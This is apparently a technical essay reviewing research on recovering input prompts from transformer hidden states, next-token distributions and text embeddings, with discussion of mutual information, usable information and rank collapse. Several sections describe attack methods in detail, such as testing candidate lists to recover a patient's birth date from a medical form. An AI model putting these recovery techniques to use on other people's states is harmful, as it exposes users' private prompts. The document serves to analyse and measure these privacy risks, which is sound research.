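The theorem covers the worst case, in which the error points directly at a wrong candidate. Random noise is much less harmful in high dimensions. Suppose each of a state's 4,096 entries receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise vector then has a length of about 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64, so the theorem requires a margin above 1.28. But a wrong candidate becomes the closest one only if the noise in its direction exceeds half its distance from the correct state, and the noise in any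 one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Even with 128,000 candidates, a margin of 0.1 would keep the chance of an error below about 4% per position for a search that picks the closest candidate. The noise also does not build up from one position to the next, because the search recomputes each state from the recovered tokens rather than from the noisy states.

Thomas and colleagues added noise to the input embeddings of Gemma-2-2B-IT and scored the recovered texts with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text appears in the same order in another and equals 1 for identical texts. For states in their original order, the best of the six layers scored 0.93 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 and 0.91 when it had one of 0.1. The attack therefore still recovered most of the text at the larger noise level, even though that noise reduced the model's own score on LiveBench,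 a general test of language, reasoning and mathematics, to 5.8% of its normal value.

### SipIt's results

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random token sequences. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds, about 139 times as long. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the difference as several orders of magnitude, but the measured times differ by about two orders of magnitude.

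HardPrompts, a gradient-based method that Wen and colleagues published in 2023, recovered nothing in 6,133 seconds. They designed it to find prompts that work well for models combining images and text, whether or not those prompts match the original. For this test, the SipIt researchers replaced its objective with the distance between hidden states. The comparison shows that optimizing this distance alone is not enough to recover a prompt, but it doesn't compare SipIt with a method built for exact recovery.

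The table lists the main recovery tests with the gradient-guided policy. SipIt recovered every token in all of them.

| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90 sentences, 10 random sequences | 20 | 28 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 from its training data | 100 | 146 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 from Wikipedia | 100 | 129 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 random sequences | 100 | 107 s |
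| Mistral-7B, FP4 weights | 50 | 10 | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FP4 weights | 50 | 10 | 549 s |

On GPT-2, SipIt took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per token for both 20-token and 100-token prompts, so the total time grew roughly in proportion to prompt length. Times varied widely between prompts. In the 20-token test, the standard deviation was 36 seconds, more than the average time.

Random sequences were at least as easy to recover as real text. The researchers suggest that the states of natural sentences are more clustered, which gives the search weaker gradients. The measured difference is less certain than their wording implies, because with 50 prompts per group, the gap between random sequences and Wikipedia text is only about 1.7 times its standard error, though the gap between random sequences and the training data is about 2.8 times. SipIt's policy does not depend on the text being plausible,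 whereas ranking tokens by likelihood would mean trying half the vocabulary on average at each position of a uniformly random sequence.

In the FP4 tests, SipIt tried an average of about 61 tokens per position for Mistral (0.19% of its vocabulary) and 269 for Llama (0.21%). The researchers conclude that the number of candidates grows in proportion to the vocabulary. The results are consistent with this, but the two models also differ in other ways. For real text, ranking candidates by likelihood may well be more efficient, since the matching attack needed only about 100 tests per position. Neither group compared the two orders on the same prompts.

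For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery took only slightly longer from the last layer's states than from the first layer's, although testing a candidate at the twelfth layer requires running twelve layers instead of one. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that deeper states contain richer information, so the search has to test fewer candidates. Another possible reason is that part of the computation does not depend on depth. In GPT-2 Small, comparing the proxy with all 50,257 embeddings takes about 39 million multiplications, roughly as many as five layers need to process one token. Counting the candidates tested at each layer would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only the times.

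### Whether the FP4 tests involved noise

The researchers present the FP4 tests as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, describing the hidden states as corrupted by quantization. Whether this is right depends on which model computed the candidates' states. If the observed states came from the FP4 model and the candidates' states from the full-precision model, the two would differ even for the correct token. If the FP4 model computed both, the correct token would reproduce the observed state up to the usual floating-point differences. The test would then run SipIt on a different model, with no added noise.

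Nikolaou and colleagues do not specify which of these they did, but their results look more like those of a test without noise. In a similar test without quantization, SipIt tried 0.21% of Mistral's vocabulary and 0.22% of Llama's, almost the same shares as with FP4. A substantial mismatch would probably have made the gradients less reliable and the search longer. Thomas and colleagues reported lower accuracy when they quantized Gemma-2-2B-IT, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.89 at 8 bits and 0.88 at 4 bits. This might be because their attack did face a mismatch between the two runs, but the models and search methods also differ. The FP4 tests show that SipIt can recover prompts from models with quantized weights, but they are not reliable evidence that it is robust to noise.

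### Searching continuously and choosing a token once

SipIt tests a token after every gradient step. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a search that finishes optimizing the proxy before it chooses a token. They used the final-layer states of GPT-2 Small and 10-token prompts.

At each position, the method improves the proxy for up to K steps, stopping early if the mean squared difference between the state the proxy produces and the observed state falls below 0.0001. It then takes the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the proxy, tests them in order of distance, and accepts the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it accepts the nearest token.

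| Steps K | Candidates C | Text | Prompts | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10.0% |
| 600 | 100 | C4 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the increase from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates. But the number of steps also doubled, and in a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84% of prompts. If the samples are comparable, more than half of the improvement came from the extra steps. The largest setting also lets the method test up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position. With all 50,257 tokens as candidates, it would find the correct one however poor the proxy was, just as a random-order search does.

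Recovery failed most often on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The researchers explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the proxy can make the wrong token the nearest. They report that content words were almost always recovered correctly and suggest that unusual strings, such as random passwords, may be easier to recover than ordinary language.

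The published counts do not fully support this. Common words would top a list of failures even if every token were equally hard to recover, because they occur more often. The 542 failures also came from only about 149 of the 450 prompts, which is more than three per affected prompt, and many of them probably occurred because an earlier mistake had made the prefix wrong. Each token's failure rate per occurrence, counting only the first error in each prompt, would be a better measure.

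Crowded embeddings do not fully explain the failures either. The method runs the model on each of the 2,000 tokens nearest the proxy, so it should reject wrong neighbors and find the correct token if it is among them. When the method fails, the proxy has probably ended up far from the correct embedding. The researchers also found that at the positions where the method failed, the correct token typically never became the nearest one, no matter how many steps the search took, which fits this explanation.

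A failed recovery can be detected without knowing the original text. After choosing a token, the method computes the mean squared difference between the state this token produces and the observed state, then adds up these differences along the prompt. When the method recovered a prompt exactly, the sum stayed around 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token made the sum jump, and it kept growing at later positions because the model was now running on the wrong prefix. By the end of the prompt, the sums for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

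Słowikowski and Majewski regard this signal as an advantage of choosing each token only once. But SipIt and the matching attack compute essentially the same quantity whenever they test a token. Any of these methods could record the distance for each accepted token and flag suspicious ones. An attacker could then return to the first flagged position and test the remaining tokens there instead of continuing with a wrong prefix. Noise in the states would increase the distances for correct tokens, making them harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

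The researchers also ran the published SipIt code on 100 of their prompts. It recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token, which independently confirms SipIt's results for short prompts on GPT-2 Small. On the same prompts, their own method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with 2,000 candidates, and 96% at 30.6 seconds with 10,000. SipIt is much faster because it tests tokens during the search, so it can stop as soon as the correct token reaches the top of the list, even if the proxy hasn't converged. Their continuous search keeps optimizing until the states almost match or the steps run out.

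## Recovering a prompt from the last state alone

The last-token state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but SipIt needs the states at every position to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues call an efficient algorithm for the last-token state alone "nontrivial and left to future work". Bell mistakenly describes SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from the last-token state in linear time.

### Why a partly correct guess goes unnoticed

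Someone who has only the last-token state can check only complete prompts, whereas SipIt checks one token at a time. In the toy model from the previous section, suppose an attacker knows that the prompt has two tokens and that its last-token state is (1.5, 0.5).

| Prompt | Last-token state | Distance from (1.5, 0.5) | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | both |
| ca | (2, 0.5) | 0.50 | second |
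| aa | (2, 0) | 0.71 | second |
| ac | (2, 1.5) | 1.12 | none |
| ab | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.41 | none |
| bc | (1.5, 2) | 1.50 | first |
| cc | (2, 2) | 1.58 | none |
| cb | (0.5, 2) | 1.80 | none |
| bb | (0, 2) | 2.12 | first |

All nine states differ, so the observed state identifies ba. But the state for ac, which has both tokens wrong, is closer to the observed state than the states for bb and bc, which have the correct first token. The attacker therefore can't tell from these distances that the first token is b.

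Without such guidance, an exhaustive search must test complete prompts. There are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 GPT-2 tokens. Testing them all at a trillion per second would take more than 10⁷⁴ years. Given the states at all 20 positions, SipIt needs at most about a million tests.

Gradients help much less here than in SipIt. SipIt adjusts one proxy vector at a time to match one observed state, which in GPT-2 Small means 768 unknowns and 768 equations. A search from the last-token state alone would have to adjust 20 proxy vectors at once, which gives 15,360 unknowns for the same 768 equations. Typically, infinitely many combinations of vectors then reproduce the state exactly, and almost none consist of real token embeddings. An optimizer can therefore match the state perfectly with vectors that are far from the prompt's embeddings.

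*SparSEEty* (2026), an attack that reconstructs text from records of which neurons a model activated for each token, also works position by position. The paper calls a joint search over all tokens infeasible because the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the text. This is true of exhaustive search but does not rule out a more efficient joint method.

Knowledge of ordinary language shrinks the search considerably. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier, there are roughly 2³⁰, or a billion, plausible texts of 10 tokens. A program that tests 100,000 prompts per second, a realistic order of magnitude for GPT-2 Small on a modern GPU, would test them all in about three hours. For 20 tokens, it would take about 370,000 years. These times are very sensitive to the assumed 3 bits, which is probably too low for the opening words of a text. At 5 bits per token, even the 10-token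 search would take about 360 years. Knowing the language doesn't help recover a random password, because all its possible values are equally likely.

### An inverse that exists but may be infeasible to compute

The words "and hence invertible" in the title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper are correct in the mathematical sense, but invertibility in that sense doesn't determine how long the inverse takes to compute.

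Cryptography relies on functions that appear to be injective and easy to compute but infeasible to invert. A function is one-way if a computer can evaluate it quickly, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability, when someone has chosen the original input at random. The standard candidates include modular exponentiation,

f(x) = gˣ mod p,

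where p is a large prime and the powers of g run through all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. For p = 11 and g = 2, the inputs 1 to 10 give 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. These are all different, so the output 3 can only come from the input 8. With 11 as the prime, anyone can find this from a table. If p has 2,048 bits, computing f(x) takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, while nobody knows a practical way for a conventional computer to recover a random x when p is well chosen.

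The example shows that injectivity alone does not make inversion practical, but not that a transformer's last-token state is hard to invert. Nobody has proved that it is. Even for modular exponentiation, hardness is an assumption, because proving that any one-way function exists would also prove that P differs from NP, which is an open question. Decades of failed attempts to invert exponentiation efficiently support that assumption, whereas few researchers have tried to recover exact prompts from last-token states. An engineer could presumably choose weights that make a transformer compute a one-way function on short inputs. That artificial model would be hard to invert, but a model trained on text might be much easier.

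Trained models may be easier to invert because their hidden states vary smoothly with the input embeddings and similar texts often have similar states, so even a wrong guess may provide some information about the prompt. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published either an efficient algorithm for exact recovery from a single decoder state or a proof that none exists.

### Testing a list of candidates

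An attacker who already has a list of possible prompts can test each one against an observed last-token state, even if nobody can read the prompt directly from that state. They run the model once on each candidate and compare the resulting last-token state with the observed one. The correct candidate reproduces the observed state up to floating-point differences.

One-way functions have the same weakness. If someone picks the exponent x from a list of 1,000 known numbers, an attacker can find it by computing f for each of them.

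The method works well when most of the prompt is known. If an attacker knows the exact wording of a medical form except for the patient's date of birth, a century of dates gives about 36,500 candidates. Adding an unknown name from a list of 10,000 raises the number to about 365 million, and testing them all is still feasible with a small model. But the attacker has to know the rest of the prompt exactly. If the real form contains one more comma, no candidate will match, and the closest one may not have the right date.

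Bell uses this kind of ranking to measure privacy. In the main tests, Bell adds noise to one state from a model's middle layer, and the attacker compares the noisy state with the states of 50,000 candidate texts.

### Inverters that learn from examples

When there is no list, an attacker can train a second neural network, called an inverter, to produce the prompt from the vector. The training data are many pairs of prompts and vectors. The inverter can use regularities in language to fill in what it cannot recover from the vector, so its output is usually fluent but may be wrong.

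*Language Model Inversion* (2023) introduced an inverter that takes a model's probabilities for the next token as its input. It cuts the list of 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and feeds them to T5, a language model that reads one sequence and writes another. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that this input is essentially the last-token state in another form. Let h be the normalized last-token state of the final layer, and let wᵢ be the row of the output matrix for token i. For any two tokens i and j, the definition of softmax gives

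log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h.

Each such difference is a linear equation in h. With d suitable tokens i and a fixed j, there are as many equations as unknowns, so the differences determine h. The researchers used 100 more tokens than necessary and chose them at random, because some tokens have almost redundant rows.

T5, trained on prompts from a collection of two million instructions, recovered 24.3% of held-out prompts exactly from a single next-token distribution of Llama 2 Chat, and 27.0% from one of the base version. It did much worse on other kinds of prompts. The table shows exact recovery for Llama 2 Chat, including results for T5 variants that also receive the distributions from later steps of the model's answer.

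| Test prompts | 1 step | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out instructions | 24.3% | 40.5% | 51.1% |
| Coding tasks | 3.2% | 23.4% | 60.5% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 1.5% | 6.6% | 13.0% |

Llama always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt determined every later step. If the first state identifies the prompt, it also determines all the later states, so in principle they add no information. Yet using them raises exact recovery of the coding prompts from 3.2% to 60.5%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the model may not reveal some parts of the prompt until later in its answer. The inverter can evidently recover those parts much more easily from the later states than from the first.

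Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, worked with last-token states from inside the model. They trained a small adapter network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to turn one state into several artificial token embeddings. A second language model, which they left unchanged, then uses these embeddings to write out the text. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order.

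For 16-token passages, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 across models and was highest for Gemma-7B. Scores were much lower for longer passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 was about 0.60 for 8 tokens and 0.36 for 64. With Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.46 for 16 tokens to 0.30 for 128 and 256. Part of the score for long passages must come from common words such as "the" and "of", which almost any two English texts share.

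The inverter recovered the topic better than the details. One passage introduced a list of submissions for the best foreign-language film award at the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films. The inverter produced an almost identical sentence about the 80th awards and 14 films. When the researchers trained the adapter on states paired with unrelated passages, its performance collapsed, which shows that it uses the state rather than simply producing typical Wikipedia sentences.

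Bell measured exact recovery directly on GPT-2 Small. Given one state without added noise, a decoder with 57 million parameters, trained on 500,000 pairs, recovered no prompt exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right. A similar decoder that received the states at all positions recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly. Bell trained the two decoders differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing states, but the decoder with one state did worse, as the search-space calculation suggests.

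*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) aims only to recover the meaning of the prompt. The attack first estimates a hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B from physical measurements of the device that runs the model. A small network then expands the state's 2,048 numbers into 48 vectors, and T5 writes the prompt from them. Because Llama's weights are public, the researchers could generate 2.68 million training pairs themselves.

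### Better results with text embeddings

Exact recovery from a single vector can work much better for text embeddings, the vectors that search systems store to find documents with similar meanings. These embeddings come from models built to compare texts, so the results do not carry over to the hidden states of a decoder-only language model. The main method, vec2text, uses an inverter to propose a text. It then repeatedly computes the text's embedding and uses a second network to revise the text based on the difference from the target embedding. In its best published setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

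Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to newer embedding models, with at most five corrections per text. For texts of 60 to 80 characters, the best result was 47.4% exact recovery, ignoring capitalization. It came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on instructions about health, which often follow the same patterns. On general instructions, the recovery rate for the same model was 24.5%. The researchers trained each inverter only once and used fewer corrections than they could have, so these figures are not an upper limit on what an attacker could recover.

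The correction step, however, did not help with last-token states. Zhao and colleagues trained vec2text on states from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. After 50 corrections, ROUGE-1 was still 0.38 for Mistral and had fallen from 0.37 to 0.35 for Llama. They suggest that last-token states give the corrector less useful feedback than text embeddings do. The toy model shows how this can happen, since a guess with more correct tokens can produce a state farther from the target.

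An attacker could still try to repair an inverter's output by exhaustive search, checking each candidate prompt against the observed state. Whether this is practical depends on how many tokens are wrong. For a 16-token prompt and Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, trying every replacement of a single token takes about 2 million tests. Two wrong tokens in unknown places require about 2 × 10¹² tests. *Rep2Text* gets roughly half the tokens wrong at this length, which would require about 10⁴⁵ tests.

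## Whether models discard information about their input

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a transformer preserves all information about its input. This is correct for Shannon information, assuming exact arithmetic. Researchers who say that models compress or forget their input often mean a different kind of loss, which injectivity does not rule out.

### Entropy and mutual information

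The entropy of a random prompt S is the average uncertainty about which prompt it is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of the prompt s and the sum runs over all prompts. Four equally likely prompts have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The conditional entropy H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the hidden state R. The mutual information is the difference:

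I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R).

In an injective model, the hidden state R determines the prompt S, so H(S | R) = 0 and I(S; R) = H(S). For almost every parameter setting, the model is injective at all layers at once, so both equalities hold for the last-token state at every layer.

The hidden state also contains as much information about any property of the prompt, such as its topic, as the prompt does. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with something else. The state is computed from the prompt, so it can't contain more information about the topic, and it can't contain less because the prompt is also a function of the state.

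Collisions reduce mutual information in proportion to how often they occur. If two of four equally likely prompts shared a state, one bit of uncertainty would remain half the time, and the mutual information would fall from 2 bits to 1.5. If 1% of prompts each shared a state with one other, equally likely prompt, the loss would be only 0.01 bits.

Rounding can cause a much larger loss. The last-token state of GPT-2 Small, stored in 16-bit numbers, holds at most 12,288 bits, while a uniformly random prompt of 1,024 tokens has an entropy of about 15,990 bits. The state is therefore missing at least 3,700 bits of information about the prompt.

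### The same is true of a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a short code that looks random. If the function has no collisions on a given set of prompts, the code has the same mutual information with the prompt as an injective model's hidden state, namely the prompt's entropy H(S), and it contains all the information about the prompt's topic and language. But changing one comma changes about half of the code's bits, and the only known practical way to find the topic from the code is to hash candidate texts and compare the results.

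The mutual information between prompts and hidden states depends only on which prompts produce different states, not on how those states represent the prompts. If an engineer replaced each distinct hidden state with a unique arbitrary code, the mutual information would stay the same, but the later layers could no longer predict the next word.

### Pimentel's argument about probing

Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a linguistic property from a network's hidden states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked what such experiments can show if their purpose is to measure mutual information. They studied BERT, a transformer in which every position attends to the entire sentence. One property they examined was a word's part of speech, such as whether "love" is a noun, as in "love is blind", or a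 verb, as in "they love music".

They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences. Under that assumption, they proved that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about its grammar, which depends on the language and not on BERT.

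Pimentel and colleagues called their assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. That is a weak argument, as the toy model with equal attention weights showed. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues replaces the assumption with a proof for decoder-only models, though not for BERT. (In its literal form, the assumption is false for decoder-only models. It requires two different sentences to have no vector in common, but "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" have the same states at their first two tokens. The result about information only needs the full sets of vectors to differ.)

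The experiments also produced a result that is impossible for true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on BERT's vectors in 11 languages, and on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. Under the assumption, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it should contain at least as much information as fastText's. In Turkish, however, the probe's remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of the 11 languages.

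The researchers attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited training set. Their estimates therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can extract the property. They recommend that future work define this ease of extraction precisely.

### The information bottleneck dispute

A similar problem arose in a debate over whether neural networks learn by discarding information. The information bottleneck is a proposal for what a good representation T of an input X should do: retain what helps to predict a label Y and drop the rest. Formally, it minimizes

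I(X; T) − βI(T; Y),

where a larger β gives more weight to prediction.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both terms during training. Their small networks received one of 4,096 equally likely 12-bit patterns and predicted a yes-or-no label. The neurons used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To compute mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into.

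Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They believed that this compression largely explained why the networks avoided overfitting, and that it came from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

But Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true mutual information could not have changed. Since tanh is strictly increasing, a tanh network gives each of finitely many inputs its own state for all but a measure-zero set of weights. Every layer, even one with only a few neurons, then has the full 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. Nikolaou and colleagues later made the same kind of argument for transformers. With small enough bins,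 the measured values did approach 12 bits.

To see how the apparent loss arises, suppose a single neuron receives an input x that is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and outputs tanh(wx).

| Weight w | Outputs for x = 1 and x = 2 | Bins used by all four inputs | Binned information | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 and 0.762 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 0.995 and 0.99999 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

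As training increases the weight, the four outputs move towards −1 and 1 until some share bins. The binned information falls by half, although all four outputs remain different.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase with tanh. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the binned information about the input rose throughout training in all ReLU layers. The binned measure therefore showed a loss in tanh networks, which lose nothing, but no loss phase in ReLU networks, even though ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero. Saxe and colleagues also found comparable compression when they computed each gradient on the entire training set, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent was not its main cause.

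Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned measurements track how closely the hidden states of inputs from the same class cluster. They also added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information depend on how far apart the states are. In their experiments, the mutual information fell when states from the same class moved closer together. Both Goldfeld's and Saxe's groups found evidence against the idea that compression causes good generalization. For instance, Saxe and colleagues trained networks that generalized without compressing.

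When researchers add noise to measure how much information a network keeps about its input, the result depends on how much noise they add. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but whose hidden values have different mutual information with the input once noise is added to them. For example, doubling all hidden values and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but makes the hidden values easier to distinguish under noise of a fixed size.

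Goldfeld and colleagues avoid some of this arbitrariness by adding noise to the network during both training and use, and checking how much it can tolerate. On handwritten digits, the network made an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with 0.5. Noise of 0.1 therefore removes only details that the network doesn't need to classify digits, whereas noise of 0.5 changes the network itself.

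Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already noted that, for deterministic functions, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They proposed adding noise to fix this, but the networks they measured were deterministic.

### Usable information

Instead of adding noise, one can limit what the decoder may compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a class V of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones. A decoder f sees the state r and assigns a probability f[r](y) to each possible value y of the quantity of interest. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest average loss that its decoders can reach:

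H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)], over all f in V.

H_V(Y) is the corresponding loss for decoders that ignore the state. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller classes, computation can increase it, whereas computation can never increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text determine each other if the reader has unlimited computing power, so they contain the same Shannon information. For a reader who only understands ordinary language, decryption raises the usable information from almost nothing to nearly everything in the message.

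For example, suppose a state has two entries, b₁ and b₂, that are independent random bits, and let Y be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The state determines Y, so the mutual information between the state and Y is 1 bit.

A linear decoder computes a score z = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c and predicts Y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| State | XOR | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | c |
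| (1, 1) | 0 | c + w₁ + w₂ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | c + w₁ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | c + w₂ |

The two states with XOR 0 have the same average score, m, as the two with XOR 1. The loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing each score with m can't increase the average loss. When every score is m, the average loss is smallest at m = 0, where the decoder gives both answers a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the state, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits.

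One hidden layer is enough to change this, because

XOR = ReLU(b₁ + b₂) − 2 ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1).

A decoder that can compute this expression obtains the full 1 bit. If a layer of the model computes it and stores the result as a third entry, a linear decoder can obtain the bit too. The layer thus increases the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit without adding any Shannon information.

The result also depends on the loss function. A linear decoder that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is right 75% of the time, even though the linearly usable information is zero. Usable information is defined with a loss that penalizes confident errors, and here that penalty cancels the gain from the correct answers.

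*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a quantity but low usable information if it encodes the quantity in a very nonlinear form. Hidden states of language models show a similar gap. In exact arithmetic, a single state almost surely identifies the text, as do the states at all positions together. Bell's trained decoders recovered most texts exactly from the states at all positions but none from a single state.

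Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error when usable information is estimated from a sample, provided that the class of decoders is not too complex.

### Three meanings of "discard"

The claim that a model discards some property X of its input can mean at least three things that an experiment can test.

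- **X is unreadable.** No decoder from a stated class can predict X from the state better than it could without the state. In other words, the usable information about X is zero.
- **X is fragile.** X can no longer be recovered from the state after someone adds noise of a stated size or rounds the state to a stated precision.
- **X is unused.** Changing X in the state, while leaving everything else as it is, does not change a stated behavior of the model.

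A model can discard information in any one of these ways without discarding it in the others. In each row of the following table, X is a random bit that the model discards in only one way. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every entry.

| How the state holds X | What the next layer does | Can a linear decoder read X? | Does X survive the noise? | Does changing X change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
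| As the XOR of two entries | Computes the XOR | No | Yes | Yes |
| As an entry of 0 or 0.001 | Multiplies the entry by 1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| As an entry of 0 or 1 | Ignores the entry | Yes | Yes | No |

A claim that a property cannot be decoded should specify the decoder and its input. A property that a linear decoder cannot read from the state at one position may be easy to read for a network with one hidden layer, or for a linear decoder that receives the states at all positions. A claim that a model does not use a detail of the prompt should specify which outputs the experiment measured, because the detail may have no effect on the next token and still determine the model's answer 200 tokens later.

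*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* proves that the half-margin limit for rounding errors also holds for noise and is exact, because shifting the two closest states by half the margin each can move both to their midpoint. Fragility should be judged by the size of the noise relative to the norm of the states, which grows with depth. The normalized margin hardly depends on prompt length, which is evidence that ordinary texts of up to 512 tokens don't become more fragile as they get longer.

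But the margin applies to identifying the entire prompt. For a particular property, the only distances that matter are those between prompts that differ in that property. The closest pairs in the collision searches mostly differed in newlines, so erasing the number of newlines at the end of a file could take much less noise than erasing the programming language.

### Rank collapse in attention-only networks

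Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, showed that in networks made only of attention layers, the state matrix converges doubly exponentially with depth to a rank-one matrix in which every position has the same vector. The result applies to networks without MLPs and without the residual connections that add each layer's output to the existing stream.

Rank collapse makes the positions within one prompt similar to each other, but it doesn't necessarily give two prompts the same state, which is what a collision requires. Suppose the tokens a and b have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every position takes the plain average of the whole prompt. For aab, every row becomes (2/3, 1/3), and for abb, every row becomes (1/3, 2/3). Both matrices have rank one, but they are different, so the two prompts don't collide. The prompts abb and bab would collide, as in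 the earlier toy model.

When models do lose information about their input, it is mainly because the differences between prompts become small enough for rounding to erase. For example, suppose a causal network holds one number per position, starting at 1 for a and 2 for b, and each layer replaces every value with the average of the values up to and including that position. For the prompt ab, the value at position 2 falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, and is 1 + 2⁻ᴸ after L layers. For aa, it is always 1. In exact arithmetic, a linear decoder can identify the second token at any depth by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 2ᴸ. With 16-bit bf16 numbers, the two prompts have identical values after eight layers, and with 32-bit numbers after 24.

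In this example the difference only halves with each layer. Doubly exponential decay is much faster. For instance, if each layer cubed the difference, 0.1 would shrink to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁷ in three layers, and rounding would merge the positions almost immediately.

Residual connections slow the collapse. If each layer in the example adds the average to the existing value instead of replacing it, the value at position 1 doubles at every layer, while the gap between the two positions grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap therefore shrinks by a quarter per layer relative to the value at position 1. After 32 layers, it is about 0.0001 of that value, compared with 0.0000000002 without the residual connection. Rank collapse is a good reason not to build a network from attention alone, but weak evidence that real transformers lose information about their prompts.

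### Language models as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revive the information bottleneck for large language models. They argue that training is a form of lossy compression, in which a model retains only the information in its training data that is relevant to its objective. They report that pre-training produces models close to the best possible compression for predicting the text that follows. Across model families, they also find that a model's closeness to this optimum and the information in its representations predict its performance on many benchmarks.

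A language model inevitably loses information about its training data. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 128 billion bits, while a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 30 trillion bits, assuming 3 bits per token. This loss is unrelated to the injectivity theorem, which concerns the relationship between a single prompt and the hidden states that the trained model computes from it.

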